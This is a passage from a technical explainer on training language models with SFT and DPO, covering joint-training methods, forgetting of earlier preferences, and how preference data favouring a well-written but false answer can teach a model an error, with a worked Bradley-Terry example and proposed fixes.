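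One of their remedies, ALRIGHT, trains on DPO data with probability $\lambda$ at each step and on SFT data otherwise. The gap then shrinks towards zero as training continues. A second method, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever loss is currently further from its best value, after weighting. Both need little more computation than training in stages, whereas calculating both losses at every step increased the running time by more than half in one experiment.

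The experiments used Llama 3 8B with LoRA, with GPT-4 answers to Alpaca instructions for SFT and a dataset of helpful and harmless answers for DPO. The table shows three balances between the two, from mostly SFT to mostly DPO.

| Method | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
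| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

Joint training had a large effect on answer quality but only a small, mixed effect on MMLU. The results therefore support using it to balance SFT and DPO, but offer little evidence that it protects facts. To protect known facts directly, a developer would have to include factual questions in the SFT data, which is a form of replay.

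*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) used DPO with LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one preference after another, in four settings where the objectives ranged from conflicting to compatible. Earlier preferences weakened, stayed stable or improved, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong the training signal was and which objective came first. The average could also stay the same while some preference pairs improved and others got worse. The same could happen with facts, so a steady factual score doesn't mean that the model still knows the same facts.

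The second round's gradients and weight updates were nearly orthogonal to those for the earlier objective. Some methods force updates to be orthogonal to the old loss's gradient, because a small update of that kind leaves the old loss almost unchanged. These methods would have had little to remove here, yet the old preferences still changed. In a large model, however, nearly orthogonal updates can still overlap much more than random ones. Two random directions in a space of 40 million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.00016, so a cosine of 0.01 would be some sixty times larger and still look orthogonal.

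*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* uses the model's probabilities to test whether the model still favours the preferred answer over the rejected one in fixed pairs. It doesn't score the answers the model writes, and in use the model might produce neither answer in a pair.

### When the preferred answer is false

All these methods rely on the training data to reward the right thing. Preference data may not, because people and AI judges can favour a well-written answer without noticing a factual error. Suppose a user wants help planning a trip to Milan, and the judge compares a friendly, well-organised answer that places the city in Greece with a curt one that places it in Italy. If the judge picks the first, training on the pair rewards a false statement.

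The false answer doesn't have to win every comparison for the effect to be large. Suppose judges choose the Greek answer 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The model that best fits these judgements under DPO satisfies

$$\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) = \frac{0.85}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the Greek answer over the Italian one rise by a factor of about 4,800. If the model originally chose Italy over Greece nine times out of ten, it would now choose Greece 99.8% of the time. With $\beta=1$, it would choose Greece about 21% of the time. A stronger output constraint reduces the damage, but it also makes the model learn every other preference more slowly.

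When a preferred answer contains a false claim, freezing parameters can't separate the claim from the answer's style, because the training signal rewards both. Restricting the trainable parameters enough to keep the model from learning the error would also keep it from learning some of the style. Sampling answers from the model itself doesn't solve the problem either, since a reward model trained on the same judgements may give the model's false answers a high score.

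The remedy has to change the judgement. A developer could check the facts in each pair and swap the labels when the rejected answer is more accurate. In this example, the swapped pair would favour Italy, but it would also favour the curt reply. To avoid that, the developer could instead correct the country in the well-written answer, then use the corrected version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The two answers would differ only in the country, so the DPO update would directly raise the probability of "Italy" relative to "Greece" and leave the shared style alone.
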